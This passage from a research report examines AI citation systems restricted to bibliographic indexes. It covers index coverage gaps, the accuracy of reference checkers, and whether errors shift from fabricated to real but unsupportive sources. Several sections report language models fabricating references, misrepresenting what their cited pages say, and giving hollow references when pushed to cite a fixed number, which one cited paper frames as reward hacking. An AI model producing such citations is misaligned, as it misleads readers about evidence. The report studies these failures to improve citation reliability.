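In other comparisons, OpenAlex does about as well as commercial indexes or better. *Comparison of OpenAlex and Scopus coverage of German institutions' publications* (2026) reports that, for top-tier journals, OpenAlex has 2.4% fewer publications than Scopus in computer science and 2.3% fewer in materials science. These figures compare totals, so extra records in OpenAlex could hide missing ones. According to *Understanding discrepancies in the coverage of OpenAlex* (2025), OpenAlex covers African publications more extensively than Scopus or the Web of Science,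 another commercial index.

Those studies mostly count articles. OpenAlex also has records for books, reports, datasets and some software manuals, but not for patents (Borrego and Urbano, 2025, *OpenAlex*). In November 2025 it had 271.3 million works in its standard version and another 192 million in an optional expansion that default searches leave out. The expansion takes records from institutional repositories and DataCite, a registry that issues DOIs for datasets and other material.

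The choice of identifier can also exclude works. *HALLMARK*, a test of reference checkers, includes 1,036 real references, almost all to papers from major machine-learning conferences. Only 46% of these references have a DOI. A system that identified works only by DOI could not cite the rest, even if its index had a record for every one.

### Real references that checkers fail to find

Reference checkers search many of the same indexes as restricted systems, so if a checker cannot find a real reference, a system restricted to those indexes probably could not cite it. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five checkers on 104 references from three documents. They had already checked the references by hand, confirming 71 as correct and finding problems in the other 33.

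| Checker | Main databases | Correct references flagged, of 71 | Problem references missed, of 33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalluCiteChecker | ACL Anthology, arXiv, DBLP | 20 (28%) | 15 |
| Hallucinator | These three, Crossref, Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex, PubMed and others | 28 (39%) | 4 |
| CheckIfExist | Crossref, Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex | 34 (48%) | 2 |
| RefChecker | Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex, Crossref, DBLP, ACL Anthology | 36 (51%) | 1 |
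| HalRef | Semantic Scholar, Crossref, DBLP, OpenAlex | 53 (75%) | 9 |

Missing records cannot explain most of these differences. Hallucinator searches all three of HalluCiteChecker's databases and several more, yet it flagged eight more correct references than HalluCiteChecker did. Badalova and Mayr also attribute false flags to errors in extracting references from PDFs, incomplete metadata and limits on the use of search services. The checkers flag references whose details differ from the record, and a restricted system could still cite those works. The percentages are therefore poor estimates of how many works the indexes lack.

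*HALLMARK* shows the problem with relying on a single index. Models with lookup tools tended to flag a reference as fake as soon as one database had no match, although a real paper is often missing from one of the databases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly flagged 12.7% of real references without a lookup tool and 43.1% with one. GPT-5.1's rate rose less, from 41.1% without lookups to 47.8% when it could search Crossref, OpenAlex and arXiv.

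The test cannot measure how many works are missing from every index, because the researchers confirmed each real title in at least two databases before including it. A program that only checks whether a DOI works had the lowest false-alarm rate in the main comparison, 4.3%, but that rate is weak evidence about coverage because most of the real references have no DOI to check.

A checker can also achieve a low rate of false flags by accepting almost everything. CiteAnchor, the checker from Tong and colleagues, wrongly flagged only 1.9% of real references after searching several indexes and, where necessary, the web. Its underlying model, GPT-5.6 Luna, had the same rate without search, but it missed 347 of the 467 bad references, almost four times as many as CiteAnchor. The results for OpenResearcher, a weaker model, are better evidence of the value of searching. It wrongly flagged 497 real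 references without search but 128 as part of CiteAnchor, where it also caught far more of the bad ones.

In *Testing Our Foundations*, Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027) followed up by hand on 904 references that appeared to cite computing-education venues but that their software could not link to a record from the publisher ACM. Semantic Scholar's title search found nothing for 239 of them, or 26%. At most 30 of the 239 contained fabricated details. The rest failed for other reasons, such as a gap in the index, a badly extracted title or unusual formatting. The 26% overstates how much Semantic Scholar lacks, because the 904 references were those left over after an earlier round of matching.

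### New papers and little-cited papers

A restricted system cannot cite a new paper until the index adds a record of it. According to *HALLMARK*, Semantic Scholar, Crossref and OpenAlex take weeks to months to add new arXiv preprints. The arXiv search service has them immediately, but it does not cover the versions that journals and conferences publish later. A system restricted to OpenAlex might answer a question about last month's results by citing older papers, even if the right preprint has been online for weeks.

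Some literature may never be indexed. More than 94% of the Chinese-language articles that Zhang and colleagues found in OpenAlex came from its predecessor, Microsoft Academic Graph, which closed in 2021. OpenAlex has added few since. Its coverage of these journals peaks for articles from around 2010 and is much lower for recent years.

A paper that has a record can still rank below better-known work. In OpenAlex's ranking, citations can raise a paper's score by up to half. If a new paper scores 1.0 for its fit to the query and a famous paper scores 0.7, the full bonus raises the famous paper to 1.05 and puts it first. OpenScholar's keyword search is stricter, because it takes only the ten most-cited papers for each keyword.

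Citation counts can also be too low for certain kinds of work. Borrego and Urbano found an article with nine references, of which OpenAlex had kept five. The missing four were three US Department of Education documents and a monograph. If OpenAlex often loses references to reports and books, it will undercount their citations, and a ranking that rewards citations will place them too low. In the standard version of OpenAlex, 64% of records list no references.

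Missing abstracts also make papers harder to find. About 40% of OpenAlex's standard records have no abstract, partly because some publishers don't supply them. Borrego and Urbano cite a study that found that Elsevier, Taylor & Francis, IEEE and the American Chemical Society deposited no abstracts with Crossref in 2023 or 2024. If a system computes embeddings from titles and abstracts, it can embed only the titles of these papers, and a title may not mention the finding the user needs.

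The model may add its own bias when it chooses among the results. Zhao and colleagues looked at the valid references in papers that also contained unmatched ones, since a language model had probably suggested some of both. These valid references pointed to more productive and more highly cited authors than the references in similar papers did. This is only indirect evidence, because such papers tended to have less experienced authors, who may have chosen famous work themselves.

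### Records that are wrong or duplicated

An index can also contain records that a system should not cite, or should not trust. Duplicates are the mildest problem. Until 2009, ACM's library listed papers from one computing-education conference twice, in the proceedings and in a bulletin, with different DOIs. Software that removes duplicates by comparing DOIs would keep both records. If both appear among ten search results, the model has only nine different papers to choose from.

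Some records contain errors, which software will reproduce in its citations. Denny and colleagues examined 828 references whose authors did not seem to match ACM's records, and traced 229 of the mismatches to errors in ACM's stored copy of a reference that was correct in the published PDF. One stored copy split the name "Chesñevar" into "Ches nevar".

Errors in a record can hide it from a search. *Understanding discrepancies in the coverage of OpenAlex* reports that about 14.7% of OpenAlex's language labels are wrong. Zhang and colleagues found that OpenAlex labels most of its Chinese-language articles as English, so a search limited to articles in Chinese would miss them. Zhang and colleagues also found 192,108 articles that OpenAlex has but does not link correctly to their journals, and a search by journal would miss those.

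A filter for document type can also let in things that are not research. *Investigating Document Type, Language, Publication Year, and Author Count Discrepancies* (2025) compares 6.6 million OpenAlex records with the Web of Science. It identifies more than 300,000 that are labeled as articles or reviews in OpenAlex but as something else in the Web of Science. Manual checks of some of these nearly always showed that OpenAlex was wrong. For example, Borrego and Urbano searched OpenAlex for titles containing "new editor in chief" and got 1,751 results, of which 1,301 were labeled "article".

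A retracted paper normally keeps its record and DOI, so a system guaranteed to cite only works that exist can still cite it. The developer has to add a separate check for retractions.

Publishers can also put false information into an index, because Crossref does not check what they submit. Borrego and Urbano describe a 2024 study of three journals from one publisher, in which at least 9% of the references registered with Crossref did not appear in the articles. These "sneaked" references spread to other databases that use Crossref's data. The cited works may be real, but their citation counts are inflated, so a ranking that uses those counts will place them too high.

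The most serious fault an index can have for a restricted system is a record of a work that never existed. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of these records in Google Scholar, which lists some works only because other papers cite them. The share of references that lead to such a record has risen steeply since 2024 in all four collections they studied.

When a paper cites a work that is not in the index, OpenAlex drops the reference instead of creating an entry for it. This loses information about reports and books, but it should also prevent an invented reference from becoming a record just because someone cited it. An invented work could still enter the index if a publisher or repository registered it.

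### Recovering the missing works

Searching several indexes is the most obvious remedy. If one index has 80% of the works a user needs and another has 70%, and their gaps are unrelated, together they have

1 − (1 − 0.8)(1 − 0.7) = 0.94

If the second index contains only works that are also in the first, the total stays at 0.8. OpenAlex takes much of its data from Crossref, so adding Crossref to a system that already searches OpenAlex may bring few new works. Adding arXiv's own service would help with new preprints, and Wanfang with Chinese journals. The existence guarantee still holds, with I now defined as all the indexes together. However, the system has to merge more duplicates and decide which record to trust when they differ.

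Turning on OpenAlex's expansion is an easier way to reach more repository material. Borrego and Urbano say the expansion's records have lower-quality metadata, so the added coverage also brings more errors in the printed references.

Open web search can find works that no bibliographic index has, such as a report on an agency's website, but a web page is weaker evidence than an index record. CiteAnchor limits this risk by searching the web only when the structured sources have produced no plausible match. The risk also depends on the rule for accepting a page. Zhao and colleagues accepted a reference as valid if Google Scholar showed that several papers had cited the same title. This suited their purpose because it kept their estimate of invented references conservative. A writing assistant that used the same rule would accept an invented paper if several authors had copied the reference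 from one another. A safer rule would require a page for the work itself, from its publisher, author or archive.

Users can also supply their own sources, as research groups do with Munin. Uploading a work makes it citable on the day it is published, whatever its language, and gives the model the full text. This works well for people who already know the literature, but it doesn't help them find papers that nobody in their group has read. The bibliographic details also need checking, since Munin's software sometimes took the wrong title or DOI from a PDF.

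The last option is to allow references without a record but mark them as unverified. The existence guarantee would then apply only to the unmarked citations. *HALLMARK* similarly recommends that when only one source lacks a work, checkers treat it as uncertain and leave it to a person.

How much readers could trust the marked ones depends on where they came from. Let f be the share of references that are fabricated and c the index's coverage of real works. If fabricated references never match a record,

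P(real | no record) = (1 − f)(1 − c) / [(1 − f)(1 − c) + f]

Suppose the index has records for 95% of the real references in a list (c = 0.95). If people wrote the list, 2% of it might be fabricated (f = 0.02), the rate *HALLMARK* describes as realistic for conference submissions, and 71% of the references without a record would be real. If a model wrote the list from memory and half of it was fabricated, only 5% of the references without a record would be real. (Zhao and colleagues cite experiments from 2023 to 2025 in which the fabricated share ranged from 19.9% to 91.4%.) An unverified category therefore makes sense for references that a user supplies or that a retrieved paper cites. For references a model recalls from training, it would mostly bring back the fabricated citations that the restriction was meant to remove.

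## Whether errors move to real sources that do not support the claim

Restricting a model's citations to an index prevents it from citing papers that do not exist, but the claims it would have attached them to still need sources. For each such claim, the model can cite a real work that supports it, cite one that does not, or give no citation. The *error-shift hypothesis* is that the model often cites a real work that does not support the claim.

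To state this precisely, take every place in a set of texts where a model without restrictions cites a work that does not exist. Let c be the share of these places where the same model cites a supportive work once the restriction is on, u the share where it cites an unsupportive one, and a the share where it cites nothing. Then

c + u + a = 1

The larger u is, the more the errors have shifted. If a system must always cite something, a is zero and every wrong citation adds to u.

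### A tally of 100 citations

Suppose a model writes 100 citations without restrictions and another 100 for the same claims with them. The numbers are invented.

| | Fabricated | Unsupportive | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 30 | 15 | 55 |
| Restricted | 0 | 35 | 65 |

With the restriction, unsupportive citations rise from 15 to 35, but total errors fall from 45 to 35. The restriction therefore helps, even though it shifts some errors to real sources that do not support the claim.

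These totals do not determine u. If the 70 citations to real works stayed as they were, then 20 of the 30 fabricated ones became unsupportive, and u is 67%. But the restriction can also spoil citations that used to be correct, because the index may lack the paper. If all 30 fabricated citations became correct while 20 of the 55 correct ones became unsupportive, the totals would be the same, but u would be zero. It could also be 100%, if 10 of the 15 unsupportive citations became correct. The remedy depends on which of these happened. A larger index would help if the current one lacks papers that the model used to cite correctly, but it might do little for claims where the search keeps returning the wrong paper.

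Whether the restriction is worthwhile also depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If a citation to a real source that does not support the claim does h times as much harm as a fabricated one, the restriction changes the total harm from 30 + 15h to 35h, which is a reduction only if h is below 1.5.

### The experiment that would measure the shift

To measure u, researchers need to compare the same model with and without the restriction at the same places in a text. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *Citing Less Critically*. They took 1,746 papers from three language-processing conferences held in 2025, all published after the models' training cutoffs. They hid each sentence that contained a citation and asked six models to write a replacement that cited the same number of real papers. They could then compare the models' citations with the original ones at 132,913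 positions. Depending on the model, they matched between 39.5% and 81.9% of its references to a bibliographic database, compared with 86.7% of the original references. However, they had no restricted condition and did not check whether the cited works supported the sentences.

A study of the error shift could adapt this design:

1. Hide only the reference and keep the sentence. Otherwise, the model can change the claim to suit the source. When the original sentence contrasted a work with the authors' own or disagreed with it, the models in the study by Liu and colleagues wrote a supportive sentence 12.5% to 31.1% of the time.
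2. Ask one model for a source from memory, then with the restriction, and then with the restriction and the option of citing nothing.
3. Have people who do not know which condition produced each reference look for the work and read it against the sentence. Any work that supports the sentence counts as correct, even if the original authors cited another.
4. For each reference from memory that does not exist, record what the model cited at the same place with the restriction on.

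The sample would have to be fairly large. With 30 fabricated references, an estimate of 67% for u has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points. With 300, the margin is about five points.

No published study appears to have tested this. Zhao and colleagues tested how prompts that limit the years or kinds of sources affect references from memory, and they name checking whether the sources support the claims as an important next step. Topaz and colleagues suggest that retrieval could turn many references into valid ones, because models without search already named a real paper in more than 40% of responses. But this figure describes the responses that were not fabricated, so it is weak evidence about what would replace the fabricated ones.

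There are reasons to expect a fairly high u. Models invent references most often for recent and little-known papers, which an index is more likely to lack and a search is more likely to miss. *ATTRICITE* (2026), which describes a small model for finding missing citations, distinguishes a *retrieval failure*, in which the search never returns the right paper, from a *selection failure*, in which the search returns it but the model picks another. After a retrieval failure, a model that must cite something can only cite a different paper. Constrained decoding can also cause wrong citations because masking can favour an irrelevant title, as it did when the sediments paper received 60% of the citations instead of 14%.

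### Two comparisons with an unrestricted model

The closest real counterpart to the invented tally comes from Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CiteLLM*. CiteLLM is a tool that suggests references inside an editor for scientific manuscripts. It searches only the preprint servers arXiv, bioRxiv and medRxiv, and a language model ranks the results by comparing their full text with the author's sentence. Its developers took 40 sentences from published papers and collected five references for each one from CiteLLM, from Google Scholar and from ChatGPT with internet access. Human experts then judged which references were relevant and supportive. The published percentages correspond to these counts out of 200:

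| System | Not real, or not accessible | Real but unsupportive | Supportive |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 52 | 23 | 125 |
| Google Scholar, with the sentence as the query | 0 | 72 | 128 |
| CiteLLM | 0 | 32 | 168 |

Google Scholar has 52 fewer invalid references than ChatGPT but 49 more unsupportive ones, so it mostly exchanges one kind of error for the other, and total errors fall only from 75 to 72. CiteLLM also has 52 fewer invalid references but only nine more unsupportive ones, so its total is 32. Both systems return only works that exist, so the difference between them must come from how well each finds and ranks papers. By the measure of harm used above, Google Scholar is better than ChatGPT only if an unsupportive reference does less than 1.06 times the harm of an invalid one. For CiteLLM, the limit is 5.8 times.

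The tool's own developers ran this small test. It compares totals, so it cannot be used to calculate u. The systems also differ in ways other than the restriction, and the invalid column may include some real papers that the researchers could not access. One published figure does not fit the others. ChatGPT supposedly gave at least one usable reference for only 30% of the sentences, but 125 supportive references, at five per sentence, must cover at least 25 of the 40 sentences, or 62.5%. Perhaps the experts required more than support to call a reference usable.

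*MagTrace* compares three ways of using Claude Sonnet 5 to report the magnetic order of 18 materials, which is the pattern in which their atoms' magnetic moments point. The model answered six times per material from memory, six times with the abstracts from one search, and six times as an agent that could search repeatedly and read papers. When it answered from memory, it often cited papers by title alone. For 25% of the magnetic orders with a citation that the researchers could look up, none of the cited titles led to a real paper. Another model then compared the abstracts of the real papers with the claims.

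| | From memory | One search | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real citations with an abstract | 122 | 1,274 | 550 |
| Abstract contradicts the claim | 21 (17%) | 65 (5%) | 36 (7%) |

The share of contradicted claims fell when the model could search, which is evidence against the idea that retrieval simply replaces invented sources with wrong ones. But across the 108 answers in each condition, the number of contradicted claims tripled after one search because the model cited about ten times as many papers. There were also far more good citations.

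The table also leaves out abstracts that do not address the claim, which were more common than contradictions in both conditions with search. The judging model was wrong on 8 of 31 difficult cases that the researchers had labelled by hand. Most importantly, the result may not carry over to a system that only blocks unindexed titles, since such a system gives the model no text to work from.

### How often real citations fail to support their claims

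Other studies have no unrestricted condition for comparison, but they do show how many unsupportive citations remain when nearly all the sources exist.

*OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) checked 4,863 citations that three open-weight models gave while answering unsolved research questions with ten biomedical search tools. Only about 0.7% of the identifiers did not lead to a real source. A judging model then compared the title and abstract of each real source with the claim. It rated 37.4% of the sources as supportive, 46.7% as partly supportive and 15.9% as unsupportive. A second judge, Claude Opus 4.7, rated 10.6% as unsupportive. Non-experts who checked a small sample flagged fewer citations than the models did, so the true rate is uncertain. By either model's ratings, though, unsupportive citations were far more common than fabricated ones.

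In one of Jeong's examples, a model stated that a COVID-19 vaccine remained about 91% effective and gave a PubMed number. The figure was roughly right, and the model named the right trial in its text, but the PubMed number belonged to a study of eye disease. Checking the number against the records returned in the session would catch this error unless the eye study was among them. Jeong found no association between unsupportive citations like this one and whether the rest of an answer was based on real evidence. Of the answers that passed the test for evidence but contained an unsupportive citation, 73% also contained a supportive one.

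Reference answers written by models can also cite real sources that do not support the claim. A model wrote the reference answers for Jeong's benchmark, and nearly all their PubMed numbers were real. But in a sample of about 360 citations, a judging model judged that about 74% did not support the claim. Jeong therefore did not use these answers as a standard for correct citations.

Some designs guarantee that sources exist but do much worse than this. With the prefix tree in *Cite Pretrain*, about two thirds of the citations for scientific questions named a paper other than the expected one. The experts' low scores in OpenScholar's tests suggest that human citations are not a perfect baseline either.

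Legal research tools that search a database before answering can still cite real cases that do not support their claims, though some vendors have described their citations as free of hallucination. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh and colleagues (2025) put about 200 legal questions to products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it was false or cited a source that did not support its claim. Between 17% and 33% of answers were hallucinated, depending on the product. The cited cases were generally real, so a lawyer who only checked that they existed would have found nothing wrong. The hallucination rates include false statements as well as unsupportive citations, so they overstate how often citation alone was the problem. The tests date from 2024, and the products have probably changed since.

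Hong and colleagues call CiteLLM "hallucination-free" because the language model does not write the references. Here the term means only that the references exist, since their own experts judged that 16% of them did not support the claims.

The largest audit covers general web pages, many of them blogs and company sites. Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, asked ten models with web search 11,200 questions from the Stack Exchange websites. They analysed 761,495 citations to pages they could download. In 30.6% of these citations, the citing sentence seriously distorted the page or made a claim the page did not contain. In 27.1%, the page was an unsuitable kind of source for the subject, such as a personal blog cited for a medical question.

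The two problems tended to affect different models. GPT-5 chose unsuitable pages 8.0% of the time but misrepresented its pages 42.3% of the time. The corresponding figures for Claude Haiku were 30.1% and 12.3%. An index of scholarly works would exclude most blogs, but it would not stop a model from misrepresenting what it cites. An earlier test by Wu and others, summarised in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026), similarly found that about 30% of GPT-4o's statements lacked support from their sources even when the model could search the web.

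Studies can miss a shift from non-existent sources to real ones that do not support the claim if they give all errors one label or look only for fabrication. In *An Expert-grounded benchmark of General Purpose LLMs in LCA* (Donaldson, Balaji and colleagues, 2025), specialists in life cycle assessment, which measures a product's environmental effects, marked each citation as correct and relevant, non-existent, real but irrelevant, or impossible to access. These labels separate the two kinds of error, but the researchers calculated their "hallucination rate" from the share of correct citations, so the rate would stay the same if a system replaced every non-existent source with an irrelevant one.

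Bibliographic checkers can accept real sources that do not support the claim. *Source or It Didn't Happen* (Li, Lin and Ma, 2026) describes CiteTracer, a checker that sorts references into 12 categories. Three are for valid references, three for uncertain ones, and six for errors in the title, authors, venue, year, identifier or minor details. None covers whether the work supports the sentence that cites it. CiteTracer counts a reference as valid if every detail matches the record, even if it is a paper on eye disease cited for a claim about a vaccine. A restricted system could therefore get a perfect score from CiteTracer even if a third of its citations did not support the claims they were cited for.

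### Which error is easier to catch

Jeong and *MagTrace* both argue that a real but wrong source may be more dangerous than an invented one, because a reader who finds the record is more inclined to trust it. Searching for the title of a fabricated reference usually turns up no match. CiteTracer detected 97.1% of 957 references that conference organisers had rejected as fabricated.

A similar error occurs with numbers in research papers written by AI agents. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, traced 256 numbers in such papers back to the agents' files. About four in five of the unsupported numbers appeared in the files but came from the wrong experiment, measure or run. A program that only checked whether a number appeared somewhere in the files accepted 87% to 95% of these misattributed numbers. A lookup that only checks whether a cited paper exists would likewise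 accept a real paper that does not support the claim.

Even if the restriction moves errors to real sources, a reader can open those sources and see that they do not support the claim, whereas an invented source gives the reader nothing to check. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) argues that citations provide evidence, let readers trace a finding to its source, and give credit. A fabricated citation does none of these. A citation to a real source that does not support the claim provides no evidence and may credit the wrong people, but readers can still trace it. Readers can also waste time searching for a fabricated reference.

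A mismatch is easier for a reader to see when the source is further from the claim. Anyone who opens the eye study will notice that it is not about vaccines. But *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a short letter from the 1980s which reported that addiction was rare among hospital patients given narcotic drugs. Other works have cited the letter more than 1,700 times, often as evidence that opioids are not addictive. A 2017 analysis found that fewer than 20% of the citations mentioned that it covered only hospital patients. The letter is on the right subject, so a reader who skims it may find nothing wrong.

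A citation system's design probably affects which mismatches are common. Wrong papers found by search tend to be on the right subject, so they are hard to notice, while a prefix tree can produce a paper as unrelated as the one on sea sediments, which a reader would spot at once. A single count of unsupportive citations could therefore make the errors that are hard to notice look no worse than the obvious ones.

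Readers also need access to the source. *RefVerifier* (2026), a tool for checking claims against references, found free full text for 571 of 992 references. Of the rest, 231 had no free copy on the web. For these papers, readers without a subscription may have only the abstract, which might not mention the finding.

There is little evidence that people check citations carefully. Fang and colleagues interviewed 12 peer reviewers, who said that they checked only some citations and gave the task low priority. Of six computer science conferences they examined, only ICLR encouraged reviewers in its guidelines to look up citations, and none explained how to judge whether a citation supports its claim. Authors may not read closely either. Fang and colleagues cite earlier work in which 80% of authors had not read the full text of papers they cited. Seo and colleagues state that users of search assistants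 rarely open the cited pages, but they base this on other studies.

Even a lookup doesn't catch every invented source. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) describes an automatic checker that labelled 6,852 citations as real. When the researchers had a model judge them again, it classed 26.8% as fabricated and 2.7% as unverifiable. A poor checker can pass both kinds of error, which weakens the argument that fabricated references are easy to catch.

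None of these studies measures how often readers notice a fabricated citation compared with a real one that does not support the claim. Jeong presents the difference in harm as a hypothesis, and the value of h in the tally remains unknown and probably varies with the reader. An editor who searches for the title of every reference will catch most fabrications but few mismatches, while a specialist who knows the literature may notice both without opening the cited sources.

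### Leaving a claim uncited

A system can reduce u without improving its search if its permitted citations include an option such as "no suitable record" and the developer does not demand a fixed number of sources. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) suggests that telling a model to give exactly k references can push it from admitting uncertainty to supplying references with the right form but no substance. CiteLLM's test asked for five references per sentence, though some sentences may have had fewer than five suitable sources.

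An option to abstain still requires a rule for when to use it. Let p be the probability that the best available record supports the claim, w the cost of an unsupportive citation, and m the cost of leaving out a good one. Citing the record has an expected cost of (1 − p)·w, and abstaining has an expected cost of p·m. The system should therefore cite the record only if

p > w / (w + m)

If a wrong citation is three times as bad as a missing one, the system should cite only records that have more than a 75% chance of supporting the claim. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold drops to 50%.

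The probability p is hard to estimate. A relevance threshold uses the similarity between the claim and the record, but similarity mostly measures whether they share a subject. A paper that found a drug does not work can be very similar to a claim that it does. The model's own confidence may not be a good estimate either. In the *MagTrace* experiment, the model's most confident answers from memory had an average stated confidence of 87 out of 100, but only 65% were correct. The agent's most confident answers had an average of 89, and 85% were correct. These scores are for magnetic orders, not citations, but they suggest that a model's confidence is a better guide after it has read the evidence.

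A *support check* addresses the question more directly. Before the system prints a citation, a model reads the source and decides whether it supports the sentence. If it does not, the system tries another source or leaves the claim uncited. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) reports a small test of such a check. Language models had claimed 38 times that a paper they had been given came close to answering a research question, and independent checks judged 26 of these claims wrong. When the models checked the claims themselves, they rejected 21 of the 26 wrong ones and kept 9 of the 12 correct ones.

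If a check worked equally well on the restricted system in the invented tally, the 100 citations would change as follows:

| | Unsupportive | Correct | Uncited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted | 35 | 65 | 0 |
| Restricted, with a support check | 7 | 49 | 44 |

Precision would rise from 65% to about 88%, but the system would lose 16 correct citations along with 28 wrong ones. Under the rule above, this is worthwhile if a wrong citation does more than about 0.6 times as much harm as a missing one. The rates come from only 38 claims of an unusual kind, so a real system might do much better or worse.

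A stricter check fails to confirm more of the correct citations. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a program that certifies a number in a paper only if the surrounding text points clearly to the right result in the files. People judged 78 of the 85 certified numbers traceable, a precision of 92%. But the program certified only 23% of all the numbers it examined, and most of the others were traceable too (57% in one sample and 72% in another). A language model given the same evidence recognised more of the traceable numbers but accepted about three times as many misattributed ones. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore recommend sending uncertified numbers to a person instead of treating them as false. A citation system could similarly mark a source as unconfirmed instead of rejecting it.

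The result of a support check also depends on which evidence the model quotes. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) describes a test in which models had to back clinical claims with word-for-word quotations. Claude Opus 5's quotations fully supported only 37.1% of its claims. When another model searched the sections Claude had read, the share with full support rose to 85.1%. A system that rejected every claim without a sufficient quotation would have discarded many that the sources did support. It would be better for the checker to search the source before rejecting a citation.

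Different checkers may also disagree. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) reports that automatic judges apply different standards of support. It proposes measuring their errors on examples with known answers, because a majority vote among unreliable judges can still be wrong. When the full text is unavailable, as it was for 42% of the references in the *RefVerifier* test, a checker has at most the abstract. Rejecting every source whose abstract lacks the claim will remove good citations to details that appear only in the full text, while accepting all of them will leave in some citations that don't support the claim.

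Missing citations are already a common failure in some tasks. *Citation Failure* (2025) found that when a question needed one piece of evidence, models mostly failed by citing the wrong source. In two other sets of questions, most models also cited too few sources, and their precision fell as the number of citations grew. Requiring more citations in those sets would probably produce more wrong ones, and a strict check that sources support the claims would leave out even more evidence.

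The system should leave a claim uncited only when no record in the index supports it. An experiment on the error shift should therefore check whether the index contained a supporting source for each uncited claim. If it did, better search might find the missing citation. Otherwise, the system was right to cite nothing, but the claim is still in the text and may be false, especially if the model wrote it from memory. Readers may also assume that the citations on surrounding sentences cover it. The system can delete such a claim, or keep it and state that it found no source.
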